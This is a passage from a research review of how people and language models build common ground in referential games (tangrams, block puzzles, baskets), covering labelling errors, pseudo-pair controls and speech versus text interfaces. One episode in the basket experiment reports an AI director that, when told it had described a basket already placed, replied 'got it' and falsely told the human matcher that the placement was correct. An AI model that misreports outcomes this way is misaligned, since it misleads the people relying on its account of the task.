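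Different labellers can find very different numbers of discrepancies. *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind* (2025) had three models look for them in the same dialogue. A Claude model found far more than Gemma or o3-mini, which each averaged about one per utterance. Two studies that used different labellers could therefore report different totals even if their participants had behaved identically.

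These errors can change a study's conclusions. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models, then tested 2,361 hypotheses with both the models' labels and the human ones. With the best models of the time, about 31% of the conclusions were wrong, more often because they missed a real effect than because they reported a false one. Mistakes were most common when results were close to the significance threshold, as they often are in small studies of live pairs. The tasks used political texts and social media rather than dialogue, and current models are better, so the 31% figure isn't an estimate for studies of common ground. However, accurate labelling did not remove the risk of wrong conclusions in Baumann and colleagues' tests.

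The best protection against a model's labelling errors is a sample labelled by people. The sample should come from the study itself and include every condition, role and round, so that the researcher can compare error rates between them. Two people should label it independently, without knowing the condition, and the researcher should report how well they agreed before discussing their labels. Baumann and colleagues found that 100 human labels alone produced fewer false positives than the same labels combined with many uncorrected model labels. They also recommend choosing the model and prompt in advance and reporting every combination tried. With 40 pairs, people may be able to label all the messages that the main conclusion depends on.

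### The pseudo-pair control

Even with perfect labels, shared wording may not show that common ground has formed. Two people who have never met may both call a basket "brown" because it is brown. A researcher therefore has to find out how much wording a pair would share without any history together.

Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that tested models as overhearers, did this with pseudo-pairs in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*. Their human data came from 42 pairs who had played a spoken tangram game, in which one player described a highlighted piece on a board of 20 and the other had to find it. The partners swapped roles after each success, and pieces came up again at irregular intervals. Wang and colleagues then had 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents play a typed version. They call the identification of one piece a round, but this report uses "exchange" because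 the pair had not yet gone through all the pieces.

They built the pseudo-pairs as follows:

1. Take an exchange from one real pair, A.
2. Search another real pair, B, for an exchange about the same target at nearly the same point in the session. The two positions can differ by at most two exchanges.
3. Prefer an exchange with a similar number of turns and the same outcome, and relax these conditions only if nothing fits.
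4. Put the two exchanges together as if they belonged to one pair, and don't use B's exchange again.
5. Repeat this for the rest of A's session. Choose B from all the available pairs, and use each real pair only once.
6. Measure shared wording in the real pairs and the pseudo-pairs in the same way.

Both members of a pseudo-pair have practised describing the target, but not with each other. Pseudo-pairs should share less wording than real pairs if shared wording depends on the partners' history together, and about as much if it comes from the shape itself or from a common style of writing.

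A program looked for expressions that both members of a pair had used, leaving out very common words and grouping near-identical expressions, and then calculated the share of turns that contained at least one. This share was roughly one in five in real human pairs and close to zero in human pseudo-pairs. The odds that a turn contained shared wording were 6.85 times as high in the real pairs (95% confidence interval 6.51–7.20). For GPT-5, the average share was 0.979 in real pairs and 0.982 in pseudo-pairs. The odds ratio was 1.26, and its confidence interval of 0.99 to 1.61 includes 1, which would mean no difference.

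Wang and colleagues conclude that the agents coordinated without forming conceptual pacts. Description length supports this conclusion, since people's descriptions became much shorter over the session while the agents' stayed at about 90% of their original length.

### How far the GPT-5 result goes

The pseudo-pairs show that two GPT-5 agents can share a lot of wording without sharing any history. They don't rule out an effect of history, though. Shared wording already appears in 98% of the pseudo-pairs' turns, so a common history can raise this measure by at most two percentage points.

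The length of the turns helps explain the high figure. GPT-5's turns averaged about 59 words or word fragments and people's about 7. Suppose each word has a 3% chance of matching something the partner has said, regardless of history. The chance that a turn of n words contains at least one match is:

1 − 0.97ⁿ

The chance of at least one match is 19% for a 7-word turn and 83% for a 59-word turn. Longer turns would therefore count as "shared" far more often, even if the speakers were no more likely to reuse any given word. These figures are only an illustration, because real words aren't independent. Counting matches per 100 words would largely remove this problem.

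A count that isn't close to its maximum gives a less clear-cut picture. Wang and colleagues also report how many different expressions the members of each pair had in common. Dividing the totals by the number of exchanges gives these averages:

| | Exchanges per pair | Shared expressions per exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Human pairs, real | 78.3 | 0.21 |
| Human pairs, pseudo | 9.7 | 0.07 |
| GPT-5 pairs, real | 20.1 | 5.7 |
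| GPT-5 pairs, pseudo | 11.9 | 3.4 |

By this count, shared wording fell by about 40% in the GPT-5 pseudo-pairs and by about two thirds in the human ones. The agents' pseudo-sessions were shorter, which may explain some or all of their drop, since partners who say less have fewer chances to use the same expression. Still, the drop is a reason not to treat 0.979 and 0.982 as proof that the agents' history made no difference.

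Session length also affects the human result. A turn in a real human pair could match something from any of about 78 exchanges, while a turn in a pseudo-pair could match something from only about 10. The imbalance was much smaller for the agents. Human exchanges also had to involve only the same outline, even in another colour or size, whereas agent exchanges had to involve exactly the same piece. In addition, all the agents saw boards from a single human session. Each of these differences makes it easier to find a large drop in people and a small one in agents. The human drop is probably real, because it is very large and fits decades of earlier experiments, but 6.85 may overstate it. Cutting the real sessions to the length of the pseudo-sessions would give a fairer figure.

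The agents also had little time to form pacts. The software ended a session as soon as one of them revealed the hidden letters that identified the pieces, which eventually happened in all 45 sessions. A piece was the target only 1.7 times on average, compared with 3.9 times for people. Wang and colleagues partly answer this objection by showing that people cut their words by 47% between the first and second descriptions of a piece, while the agents cut theirs by 4%. This is strong evidence that the agents were slow to shorten their descriptions, but weaker evidence about whether they would have settled on particular wording with a particular partner in a longer game, especially as nothing in the instructions rewarded short messages.

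The tangram results of Jones and colleagues also suggest that shared training isn't the whole explanation. If two copies of a model understood each other automatically, they should have done well from the start, but the GPT-5 pairs did badly in the first round. However, the pairs got feedback after every choice, which could explain their later improvement even if they formed no pact.

Most importantly for live studies, this experiment did not pair people with an AI. Two copies of GPT-5 describe shapes in much the same way even before they interact, so any effect of their shared history is hard to detect. People and GPT-5 write quite differently, so pseudo-pairs should be more informative for human-AI pairs.

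To build pseudo-pairs, a researcher would combine a person's messages from one session with the AI's messages from another, matching them on basket, round, roles, model and prompt. Reshuffling the sessions many times is better than using one set of pseudo-pairs. If only 10 of 1,000 reshuffles produce as much shared wording per 100 words as the real sessions, the real figure is unlikely to be a coincidence.

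A positive result doesn't show who adapted to whom. The person may have picked up all the AI's terms while the AI ignored the person's, so the researcher should record who used each shared expression first. Pseudo-pairs also can't show whether their members would have understood each other, because those members never spoke to each other, and testing that requires a live change of partner.

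## Choosing the interface: shared views, text and speech

How partners ground what they say depends partly on what they can see and hear. A matcher can show that a description worked by putting the right basket in front of the director, but on the telephone has to say so. Clark and Brennan list eight things that a medium may allow. The table gives their classification of two media and applies the list to two kinds of AI system.

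| What the medium allows | Face to face | Telephone | AI chat window | AI voice call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being in the same surroundings (copresence) | Yes | No | No | No |
| Seeing each other (visibility) | Yes | No | No | No |
| Hearing each other (audibility) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Receiving messages without delay (cotemporality) | Yes | Yes | Roughly | Roughly |
| Both sending at once (simultaneity) | Yes | Yes | No | On some systems |
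| Turns that stay in order (sequentiality) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Going back to earlier messages (reviewability) | No | No | Yes | Only with a transcript |
| Correcting a message before sending it (revisability) | No | No | Yes | No |

When a medium lacks one of these features, some ways of grounding take more effort, and people switch to others. Clark and Brennan describe eleven sources of effort, which they call costs. The speaker has to plan and produce the utterance, and the listener has to take it in and understand it. Both partners have to deal with starting a conversation, delays, imprecise timing, changing speakers, pointing things out, mistakes and repairs.

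People often accept one inconvenience to avoid another. A letter writer can take ten minutes over a sentence because nobody is waiting. On the telephone a long pause suggests that something is wrong, so people start talking before they have found the right phrase and correct themselves as they go. Speakers also divide instructions into parts so that they can check each one. In one conversation that Clark and Brennan quote, an expert helping a novice to assemble a pump compares a small spout to the tip of an oil can, and waits for an "okay" before saying where it goes. This check takes a moment in speech, but in a chat window the expert would have to send half an instruction, wait for a typed reply and then send the rest, so it is tempting to put everything into one message.

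Typing doesn't force people to write at length, though: the human players in PhotoBook also typed, and they averaged fewer than five words per turn. With an AI partner, most of the burden of a long message falls on the person, and speech makes this worse because a listener can't skim. At 150 words a minute, a 59-word turn like GPT-5's in the pseudo-pair study would take about 24 seconds to hear.

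In that study, the people also spoke while the GPT-5 agents typed, so the medium could account for part of the difference in their turns. Typing is slower than speaking, which favours fewer words, but it also makes changing speakers harder, which favours longer turns.

### Seeing the partner's work

In a joint task, seeing the work is often more useful than seeing the partner's face. Poelitz and colleagues describe a 2000 study of bicycle repair in which people did better with a helper beside them than with one connected by audio and video. Adding video to the audio link made no significant difference.

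In *The use of visual information in shared visual spaces*, Kraut, Gergle and Fussell (2002) gave pairs of people a puzzle to build together. A shared view of the puzzle made the pairs faster and more successful, and helped them ground their conversation efficiently. Delaying the view reduced the benefit. Pairs with a restricted view tried to compensate by talking more.

A shared view could support situation awareness, which means knowing the current state of the task and what the partner is doing. A surgical nurse who sees the surgeon nick an artery can get the stitching materials ready before anyone asks. A shared view could also support grounding, because someone who sees their partner pick up the wrong piece knows that the description failed. Gergle, Kraut and Fussell (2013), in *Using Visual Information for Grounding and Awareness in Collaborative Tasks*, tried to separate these two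 effects in three experiments with pairs of students, who sat in separate rooms and talked over an audio link. One student, the director, described a pattern of four blocks, and the other, the matcher, built it on a screen. Some puzzles used plain colours, and others used tartans, which are much harder to describe.

| Experiment | What the director saw of the matcher's work | Average seconds per puzzle |
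|---|---|---|
| 1 (12 pairs) | Live view / view delayed by 3 seconds / nothing | 51 / 69 / 75 |
| 2 (32 pairs) | Live view / snapshots that the matcher chose to send | 50 / 73 |
| 2 (same pairs) | View the same way round as the matcher's / rotated view | 37 / 86 |
| 3 (24 pairs) | Whole area / area of four blocks / area of one block / nothing | 55 / 59 / 68 / 92 |

In the first experiment, pairs with a live view took about as long over tartans as over plain colours, but pairs without one took much longer over tartans. The transcripts help explain this. When the director could see the work, the matcher could silently move the right piece, and the director would go straight on to describing its position. Without the view, one director kept describing a piece after the matcher said "I got it", which could mean that the matcher had understood the description or had picked up the piece. The director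 moved on only after the matcher said it again.

The three-second delay removed most of the benefit. The same team had earlier found that communication started to break down at delays of just under a second. Studies with an AI director may face this problem too, because a model that needs several seconds to process each picture is in much the same position as a person with a delayed view.

The second experiment made grounding harder without hiding the state of the task. Gergle and colleagues rotated, and in some cases flipped, both the director's view and the director's copy of the target. The director could still check whether the blocks matched the target, but a phrase such as "to the right of it" might now mean something different to each partner. Pairs took more than twice as long and used fewer such phrases. One director instead said "keep going" seven times in a row while the matcher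 moved a block. But the partners didn't make more remarks about the state of the task, such as "OK, it's there", which suggests that they could still follow the task's progress.

By contrast, the director in the third experiment could see only a small part of the work area. Partners made more remarks about the state of the task, but their use of spatial phrases did not clearly change. One director asked the matcher to "pan across" so that the whole puzzle could be checked.

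The separation is imperfect, because enlarging the view from one block to four helped more with tartans than with plain colours, which suggests that a small view also made grounding harder. Still, the two kinds of restriction changed the conversations in different ways, and this would be hard to explain if a view served only one purpose.

Matchers in these experiments talked more when the director couldn't see their work, even though their own screens hadn't changed. They were adjusting to what their partner could see. An AI matcher that understands its partner's position should also report its moves in more detail when the director can't see them.

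### The block puzzle with GPT-4.1

Poelitz and colleagues adapted the puzzle for people working with an AI model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1. From a set of 24 pieces, the matcher has to find the four in the director's pattern, and the same four appear in every puzzle.

Each of the 40 participants worked with GPT-4.1 through typed messages. Half were directors and half were matchers. Within each role, half had a shared view with the model and half did not, which made four groups of ten. After a practice puzzle, each pair had up to five minutes for each of four scored puzzles. A pair finished a puzzle when both partners agreed that it was complete.

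The researchers expected the mixed pairs to behave like the human pairs in earlier studies. They predicted that the pairs would solve more puzzles with a shared view, would talk more and both request and make more corrections without one, and would improve with practice in both conditions. The table gives the main results.

| Measure | With a shared view | Without a shared view |
|---|---|---|
| Exact solutions | More (χ² = 11.57, p < 0.001) | Fewer |
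| Exact solutions over the four puzzles | No significant change | No significant change |
| Total words | No significant difference between the conditions (p = 0.65) | |
| Human director's words over the puzzles | Fell (F = 11.67) | No significant change |
| AI director's words over the puzzles | Little change | Fell (F = 3.91) |
| Clarifications and repairs with a human director | More | Fewer |
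| Length of the names for pieces | Fell (F = 4.04) | No significant change |

The shared view helped, as expected. Pairs without it clarified and repaired less, rather than talking more to compensate, and most of their messages simply accepted what the partner had said. Poelitz and colleagues suggest that people first tried to clear up misunderstandings, then gave up because the model didn't build on their attempts. In one session without a shared view, a human matcher placed a piece and asked the AI director, "is that right?" The AI correctly replied that it couldn't see the work, but then went on to the next piece when it could have asked the matcher to describe the board.

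People and the model also described pieces differently. One human director wrote "spiral in top left" and then asked for the checkerboard "to the right of it". The AI kept repeating longer phrases such as "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern" after there was no longer any ambiguity. Both said "the" rather than "a" from the early puzzles, as if the partner already knew which piece they meant. Poelitz and colleagues think this may be because people can reread a typed description and easily correct a mistake they can see.

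People most clearly adopted the AI's language when they picked up its numbers for pieces and positions. When the AI was the matcher, it reported that it had placed a yellow checkerboard piece "(ID 10) at position (1, 0)". Human directors then started using the numbers themselves, as in "put ID0 on 0,0", and some asked the AI to list the pieces with their numbers. This reduced how much people had to type, but they still had as much to read because the AI kept giving full descriptions along with the numbers.

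### Other explanations for the puzzle results

The finding that a shared view improved success is convincing, because the difference was large for a study of this size and agrees with the experiments on human pairs. It's less clear how the view helped. The test of success combined the two roles, although a human director sees the picture directly and an AI director depends on how well GPT-4.1 interprets it. Rotating the view or showing only part of the board would help separate grounding from situation awareness in human-AI pairs, as it did in human pairs.

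The differences from human behaviour are harder to interpret because no human pairs used the same interface. Poelitz and colleagues compared their results with those of people who spoke to each other, often with a live view. Their participants typed, used different pieces and had an AI partner, and any of these changes could have reduced the amount of talk. If two people using the same chat window also failed to talk more without a shared view, the AI would not explain the result. The researchers acknowledge that the text medium may have contributed. Testing 10 or 20 human pairs in the same interface would give a first indication of how much.

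The "shared view" also showed snapshots rather than a live board. The director received one each time the matcher sent a message to say that a move was finished. In the experiments by Gergle and colleagues, snapshots slowed pairs by an average of 22 seconds per puzzle, but this figure includes puzzles with rotated views. The reported test statistics imply a slowdown of about 10 seconds when both partners had the same orientation and 34 seconds when they did not. The puzzle study did not rotate the view, so the smaller figure is the better guide, although it comes from people who were speaking.

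The snapshots probably matter more for the amount of talk. With a live view, the matcher can move a piece and say nothing. In the puzzle study, matchers had to send a message such as "done" before the director could see anything, so the interface required acknowledgements that a shared view normally makes unnecessary. The similar word counts in the two conditions are therefore much less surprising. A live view would test the prediction more fairly, if the model could process the changing picture quickly enough.

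Fewer repairs are also to be expected without a shared view because a director who can't see that the striped piece is upside down can't correct it. The number of repairs therefore depends on how many errors the partners can notice as well as how willing they are to fix them. A researcher could use the software's record of the board to find every error and calculate what share the pair discussed. If pairs without a shared view made more errors but discussed a smaller share, this would be good evidence that they had put less effort into grounding.

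The piece numbers came from the software. GPT-4.1 moved pieces by writing commands that required a number and coordinates, and it repeated these in its messages. Only the AI matcher had the numbers at first, so the human directors must have learned them from it. Poelitz and colleagues regard the directors' use of the numbers as a conceptual pact to which only the person adapted. It shows that people will adopt terms they think the AI will understand, even unnatural ones. But "ID 18" would work with any partner who had the same list, so it is more like a catalogue part number than a pact between two partners.

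The numbers also weaken the task. The designers chose ambiguous pieces so that partners would have to work out how to describe them, and a director who knows the numbers can avoid this. The model might not reliably follow an instruction not to mention them. It is safer for the software to remove them from the model's messages, or to renumber the pieces after every puzzle so that an old number is no longer useful. To study directly how people adopt an AI's terms, the researcher could have the AI introduce an unusual descriptive name, such as "the snail" for the spiral, and see whether the person uses it with a new partner who has never heard it.

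Two of the statistical results also need correcting. Poelitz and colleagues report that the AI director's words fell significantly without a shared view, F(1, 28) = 3.91, and that piece names shortened significantly with a shared view, F(1, 28) = 4.04, both at the 5% level. The F value compares the size of an effect with the random variation in the data. The cut-off for significance depends on the two numbers in brackets, called degrees of freedom, and for 1 and 28 it is about 4.20. The p-values are about 0.058 and 0.054, so neither result is significant at the 5% level.

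The statistical software may have used a test designed for large samples, for which the cut-off is 3.84. A third result fits this explanation. The researchers report p < 0.001 for the fall in the number of shared phrases, with F(1, 28) = 12.28. The large-sample test gives a p-value of about 0.0005, but with 28 degrees of freedom it would be about 0.0016. This result is significant under both tests, while the other two are significant only under the large-sample test.

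The p-values of 0.058 and 0.054 are close to the cut-off and don't rule out real effects. But with ten people in each group, one unusually talkative participant can visibly change a trend, so these results need repeating before anyone bases an explanation on them. This applies particularly to the AI director's falling word count, which Poelitz and colleagues interpret as a lack of grounding. The study's examples of ignored questions and forgotten corrections support that interpretation better, although they don't show how often such failures happened.

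### Talking to an AI instead of typing

Speech would make it easier for people to use the short checks and acknowledgements that human pairs rely on. In *What Changes When the Interlocutor Is an AI?*, Scheinberg, Kahsay and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens with an AI partner. Their participants were 78 university students learning German. Each student did a spot-the-difference task once with a classmate and once with gpt-realtime, an OpenAI model that takes in and produces speech directly. The partners had slightly different pictures of rooms in a haunted house and had to find the differences by talking in German. Some worked with the classmate first and others with the AI.

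| Average per conversation | With a classmate | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 764 seconds | 608 seconds |
| Student's turns | 66.5 | 22.2 |
| Student's words per turn | 12.1 | 18.0 |
| Student's share of the time | 48% | 37% |
| Gap before the student replied | 0.32 seconds | 0.61 seconds |

The conversations with the AI were much more one-sided than those with a classmate. Multiplying turns by words per turn suggests that students said only about half as much to the AI as to a classmate. The AI also took up more of the conversation than a classmate did, even though the researchers had told it to speak in one or two sentences and had limited the length of its answers. A spoken interface therefore doesn't guarantee the quick back-and-forth that people use to check understanding.

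The students picked up language from the AI. It introduced more than twice as many new words as a classmate (80 against 36), and students adopted 9% of them, compared with 16% of a classmate's. After adjusting for how much each partner and student had said, Scheinberg and colleagues found no significant difference in the adoption of words. Students repeated recent grammatical patterns more often with the AI, even when the comparison included the same number of recent patterns from each partner. This fits Pickering and Garrod's priming account and is another reason not to treat reuse as proof of common ground. The study measured turn-taking, reuse and opinions, but not whether partners had the same object in mind.

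Several things besides the kind of partner differed between the two conversations. Classmates looked at pictures and met in person or on Zoom, where they could use gestures and facial expressions. The AI had only sound, and it worked from a written English description of each room because it had invented too many details when the researchers gave it the pictures. The participants were speaking a foreign language, so they probably needed more time to plan than fluent speakers would.

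The software that decides when a person has finished speaking could also have affected the results. Scheinberg and colleagues set it to respond after 0.2 seconds of silence. They counted only pauses of at least 0.3 seconds within a student's turn, and found that these took up less of the students' turns with the AI (12% against 15%), which they interpret as greater fluency. But if the AI started speaking during a pause, the pause would no longer fall within the student's turn, so it wouldn't be counted. The students' turns were longer with the AI, so the AI can't have interrupted every hesitation, but the size of the difference in fluency is uncertain.

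### What a fair comparison of text and speech needs

Nobody typed in the German study, so it can't show whether speech works better than text. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (Wuttke, Lang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two, but in interviews rather than a joint task. The researchers randomly assigned 1,039 people in Germany to discuss migration policy with an AI by voice, by chat, or by whichever they preferred. People who spoke took less time and used about twice as many words as people who typed (609 against 300 on average). In the chats, answers became shorter after about the tenth exchange, which the researchers attribute to fatigue.

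Over 40 exchanges of a typed matching game, descriptions may get shorter partly because people are tired of typing, and not only because they have built common ground. Comparing pairs that see the same objects again with pairs that always see new ones would show how much of the shortening is due to fatigue and general practice.

Lost participants and differences between the two systems complicate the interview comparison, even though the researchers assigned people to voice or chat at random. Only 571 people remained in the analysis. Some had dropped out of the interview, most often in the voice group, and about a quarter of all participants were lost because the software couldn't match their interviews to their survey answers. The two versions also used different models, GPT-4o for chat and gpt-realtime for voice, with slightly different prompts, and people could interrupt only the voice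 interviewer. Wuttke and colleagues rightly describe their results as a comparison of two complete systems rather than of speech and text alone.

In *Voice-based debate with an AI adversary is associated with increased divergent ideation* (Jain and Wang, 2026), 203 business students had 957 debates with an AI about company strategy, choosing each time whether to speak or type. The prompts and materials were the same either way. The same student used about 263 more words when speaking, repeated words more and covered a wider range of ideas. Most students used both methods, so the results don't simply reflect talkative people choosing to speak. But students might have chosen speech when they had more time or more to say, and only random assignment can rule that out.

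The extra words and repetition in speech could raise a session's score for shared wording even if the partners don't agree more strongly on names. Counting matches per 100 words would help here too, and researchers should make separate pseudo-pairs for speech and text.

A fair test for a matching task would randomly assign people to speak or type, with both human and AI partners in each medium. Including human partners would show whether a change in medium affects conversations in general or only those with an AI. The researcher would also need to keep the following the same:

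- **The model and its prompt.** The simplest way is to use one text model for both, with software that turns the person's speech into text and reads the model's replies aloud. A model that processes speech directly can be a separate condition.
- **What each partner can see.** Both media need the same pictures and the same shared view, updated equally quickly.
- **The amount of practice.** Pairs should complete the same number of rounds, because a fixed time limit would give faster speakers more of them.
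- **The response delay and the limit on message length.** The researcher should also record how long a silence the AI waits for before it speaks.

The software should save the person's recording and the text the model received. Otherwise the researcher can't tell whether the model misunderstood "the twisted handle" or the speech recogniser transcribed it incorrectly.

Even with these controls, speech and text differ in several of the ways on Clark and Brennan's list. A researcher who wants to know which difference matters can change them in steps:

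| Version | Hear each other | Both speak at once | Go back to earlier messages | Correct before sending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chat in which messages soon disappear | No | No | No | Yes |
| Voice messages that play once | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Live speech, one person at a time | Yes | No | No | No |
| Live speech with interruptions | Yes | Yes | No | No |

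If pairs start asking more questions when messages disappear, for example, being able to reread them had probably made those questions unnecessary. Few studies could recruit enough pairs to test all five versions, so it makes sense to choose the two that differ in the feature being studied.

Some newer systems combine speech with visuals. In *VoCa*, Ge, He and colleagues (2026) describe a voice assistant that draws and writes on a canvas while it talks. Before building it, they watched six pairs of people use a digital whiteboard in 18 discussions. People spoke and pointed to refer to something already on the board in 17 of the discussions, and returned to earlier content in 12. A canvas can therefore provide some of the reviewability that speech lacks. Eighteen people then used the assistant for five days, but the study had no typed version for comparison.

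A shared view should also save more effort in speech than in text. A director who is speaking can watch the matcher's hand and say "left a bit, stop", but a director who is typing has to look away and will often finish the sentence too late. The small effect of a shared view on word counts in the GPT-4.1 puzzle study may therefore not carry over to a spoken version.

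## Comparing human pairs, AI pairs and mixed pairs

A mixed pair can do badly for reasons other than the interface. The objects may be too hard for anyone to describe, the model may be unable to tell them apart, or the person and the model may communicate poorly even though each is competent. A researcher who tests only mixed pairs can't tell which of these explanations is correct.

Human pairs show whether common ground can form in the task. If human pairs also don't improve, the problem is probably the objects, the instructions or the chat window. AI pairs show whether the model can see the pictures, follow the rules and use a description from a partner that writes the way it does. Mixed pairs most closely resemble ordinary use. Researchers need to test the AI as both director and matcher in these pairs, because describing an object and finding it from a description are different skills.

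| Human pairs | AI pairs | Mixed pairs | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Poor | Poor | The task or the interface is too hard |
| Good | Poor | Poor | The model has trouble with the task, whoever its partner is |
| Good | Good | Poor | The person and the model misread each other, or one of them gives up |
| Good | Good | Good | The model can do the task with people, though perhaps without forming pacts |

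Two experiments from early 2026 included all three kinds of pair. In both, mixed pairs did worse than human pairs. But AI pairs got steadily worse in one experiment and reached near-perfect accuracy in the other.

### The basket experiment

Zeng and colleagues tested every combination of person and model on the basket task, with GPT-5.2 as the AI. The director described 12 baskets in order, and the matcher tried to rebuild that order from a set that included six extra baskets. The paper's main text gives the number of extras as four, but its picture shows six, and the AI matcher's instructions number the candidates from 1 to 18.

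The table shows each kind of pair's accuracy in the first round and the average change from one round to the next. "Descriptive words" are the content words that directors used to describe the baskets. An asterisk marks a statistically significant trend.

| Director and matcher | Pairs | First-round accuracy | Accuracy (points) | All words | Turns | Descriptive words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
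| Human and human | 32 | 80% | +4.0* | −75* | −4.1* | −37* |
| AI and AI | 18 | 92% | −5.3* | +11 | −0.3 | −2 |
| AI and human | 17 | 85% | −15.3* | −25 | +0.2 | −37* |
| Human and AI | 22 | Lowest of the four | −1.1 | −129 | −5.7* | −32* |

Human pairs behaved much like the students in the older card experiments. They passed 90% accuracy by the fourth round while writing less and taking fewer turns. One pair finished the session in 28 minutes with two errors, both in the first round. By the third round, they were calling one basket a "scary rodent", a name that included words from the matcher.

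AI pairs had the best score in the first round, at 92.2%, but their score fell in each later round, to 90.1%, 84.4% and finally 76.6%. They wrote about 1,350 words in the first round, or about 113 per basket, which was roughly three times as many as human pairs wrote. They wrote about the same number in the last round.

Accuracy fell most steeply when an AI directed a person. Losing 15 points a round from a start of 85% would leave a pair at about 40% by the fourth round. These AI directors shortened their descriptions as quickly as human directors did, by 37 words a round, but they reused a smaller share of their earlier words in each later round. They were saying less without settling on names, so description length alone is not enough to show that a pair is forming pacts.

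The participants noticed the difference. After the last round they rated their partner from 1 to 5:

| Average rating | Human partner, rated by directors | Human partner, rated by matchers | AI matcher, rated by human directors | AI director, rated by human matchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 4.69 | 4.81 | 2.59 | 2.76 |
| Helpfulness | 4.25 | 4.88 | 2.86 | 2.59 |
| Understanding | 4.53 | 4.63 | 2.55 | 3.18 |
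| Adaptability | 4.63 | 4.69 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Improvement in the collaboration | 4.47 | 4.88 | 2.77 | 2.12 |

The people whose accuracy fell furthest gave the lowest rating, 2.12 for improvement. They also gave the AI director its best rating, 3.18 for understanding. The difference between 3.18 and the 2.55 for AI matchers could easily be chance, because there were only 17 of these people and their answers varied widely. On a scale from 0 (definitely AI) to 100 (definitely human), people placed human partners at 77 on average and AI partners at 13, so some of the low ratings may reflect what they thought of AI in general.

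### How the result depends on who directs

Pairs with a human director and an AI matcher performed poorly at the start and did not improve. They also used more words and turns than any other kind of pair. Pairs with AI directors wrote far more than pairs of two humans, but the paper's conclusion wrongly extends this to all pairs with human directors.

Most of the extra text in these pairs probably came from the AI. Human directors used only about 100 more descriptive words per round with an AI matcher than with a human one, or about eight per basket. Human matchers usually replied "done" or "got it", whereas AI matchers tended to repeat the whole description and often asked the director to confirm it. Zeng and colleagues think the AI failed to judge how much confirmation its partner needed. The instructions probably contributed, because AI matchers, unlike people, were told to explain which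 features they were using to narrow down the choice.

Even so, one of the paper's examples of failure looks partly like success. A human director described a rabbit-shaped basket, the AI matcher asked whether it had little feet, and the director said yes. In the third and fourth rounds, the director mentioned the feet without being asked, and the AI placed the basket at once. The pair needed four messages for this basket in each of the first two rounds, but only two in each of the last two. Zeng and colleagues stress that the AI kept bringing up the rabbit's red eyes after the director had stopped mentioning them. This repetition was wordy, but the pair still did less work than before and used a detail that the AI had introduced and the director had accepted.

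When the AI directed, people had a different problem. In a session that Zeng and colleagues reproduce, the AI described a deep, rounded basket with a dark handle and a band below the rim. The human matcher replied that two baskets fitted and asked for more detail. The AI said the correct one was darker and had a narrower band, and the matcher found it. In the second round the AI gave almost the same description, and the matcher had to ask four more questions about the band and the body. In the third round the AI described a different basket, one shaped like a cat's head, and the matcher said "done". In the fourth it described another wrong basket. When the matcher pointed out that this one was already in place, the AI said "got it" and told the matcher that the placement was correct.

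Human pairs struggled with the same two similar baskets. One human director later referred to "the one we worked hard on last time", which only that director's matcher could have understood. The AI director had just as much discussion but took nothing from it that would shorten the next round.

Accuracy fell nearly three times as fast when the AI directed a person as when it directed another AI, although the director was the same model with the same prompt. The matchers' replies may explain part of this. An AI matcher that writes "placed the tall cylindrical basket in slot 9" leaves a record of the director's progress in the chat, while a person who writes "done" leaves almost none. A researcher could test this by having the software log every placement in the chat. Some human matchers also stopped asking questions, so they were less likely to catch the director's mistakes.

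### Losing track of the task

The pair lost a point when the AI director switched to the cat's head, because the software compared the final order with the target order. The switch was not a failure to ground, since the matcher may well have understood the description and picked the basket it described.

A single ordering mistake can greatly lower a pair's score in such a task. Suppose a director skips the fourth basket and describes the fifth in its place, then the sixth in place of the fifth, and so on. Even if the matcher understands every description and puts each basket where the director says, only the first three will be right, and the pair will score 25%. Zeng and colleagues say that AI directors occasionally described baskets in the wrong order in later rounds, and that this contributed to the fall in accuracy.

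Two separate scores would show how much it contributed. The first is the share of descriptions that fit the basket the director was supposed to describe, which measures whether the director kept track. The second is the share of descriptions for which the matcher chose the best-fitting basket, which measures understanding. People who don't know which basket was the target would have to judge the fit. The paper reports neither score.

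Wrong descriptions can also distort the measure of shared wording. If the director describes the cat's head when the target is the dark-handled basket, the description will share few words with the last round's description of the basket, and the director will appear to have abandoned an old name. The falling overlap in pairs with an AI director and a human matcher may therefore come partly from directors losing their place rather than changing their wording.

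The setup made it harder for the model to keep track of the baskets. It saw the current round's baskets once, at the start of the round, and no pictures from earlier rounds, because a human participant couldn't see those either. But a person remembers roughly what the baskets looked like, while the model had only the old messages. It could read that the partners had once discussed a "boxy picnic basket", but not check which basket that was. Its instructions also stated that feedback from previous rounds showed "DIFFERENT baskets", when the same baskets returned in a new order. If the model took this as true, it had no reason to reuse a name.

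In their later study of AI pairs, Zeng and colleagues instead kept the pictures from every past round in the model's record, labelled by round and marked to show which placements had been right. They put the current baskets last. They also gave the matcher a picture of its work so far in place of a list of numbers, and told both models that the same baskets would return and that they should reuse useful names. Accuracy was then high over five rounds, even with GPT-5.2 and a prompt much like the original.

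With that prompt, GPT-5.2 pairs still wrote too much, averaging 1,251 words a round compared with about 1,390 in the original experiment. The changes seem to have restored most of the lost accuracy but barely reduced the wordiness, which suggests that the two problems had different causes. The original paper based its conclusion that GPT-5.2 "showed no hint of any ability to build common ground" partly on the falling accuracy of AI pairs. That evidence is now weak, but the evidence from long descriptions and poor repairs still holds.

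Losing track and failing to ground interact, though. People also lose their place, and their partners correct them. When the matcher said that the basket was already in place, the AI had enough information to notice its mistake. It replied "got it" instead, a grounding failure that turned a slip into an error. The later study included no people, so nobody knows how far accuracy would fall in pairs with an AI director and a human matcher under the corrected setup. Until someone repeats that condition, the loss of 15 points a round is evidence about one particular system and much weaker evidence about GPT-5.2 as a conversation partner.

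### The tangram experiment

In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, partners swapped roles after each tangram. The matcher had to choose a figure based on a single description, and then both partners saw the right answer. Each session had five rounds (called "blocks" in the paper) of ten figures. The AI was GPT-5 at its low reasoning setting. It received the same instructions as the human participants, plus some on how to format its answers.

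| | Human pairs | AI pairs | Mixed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
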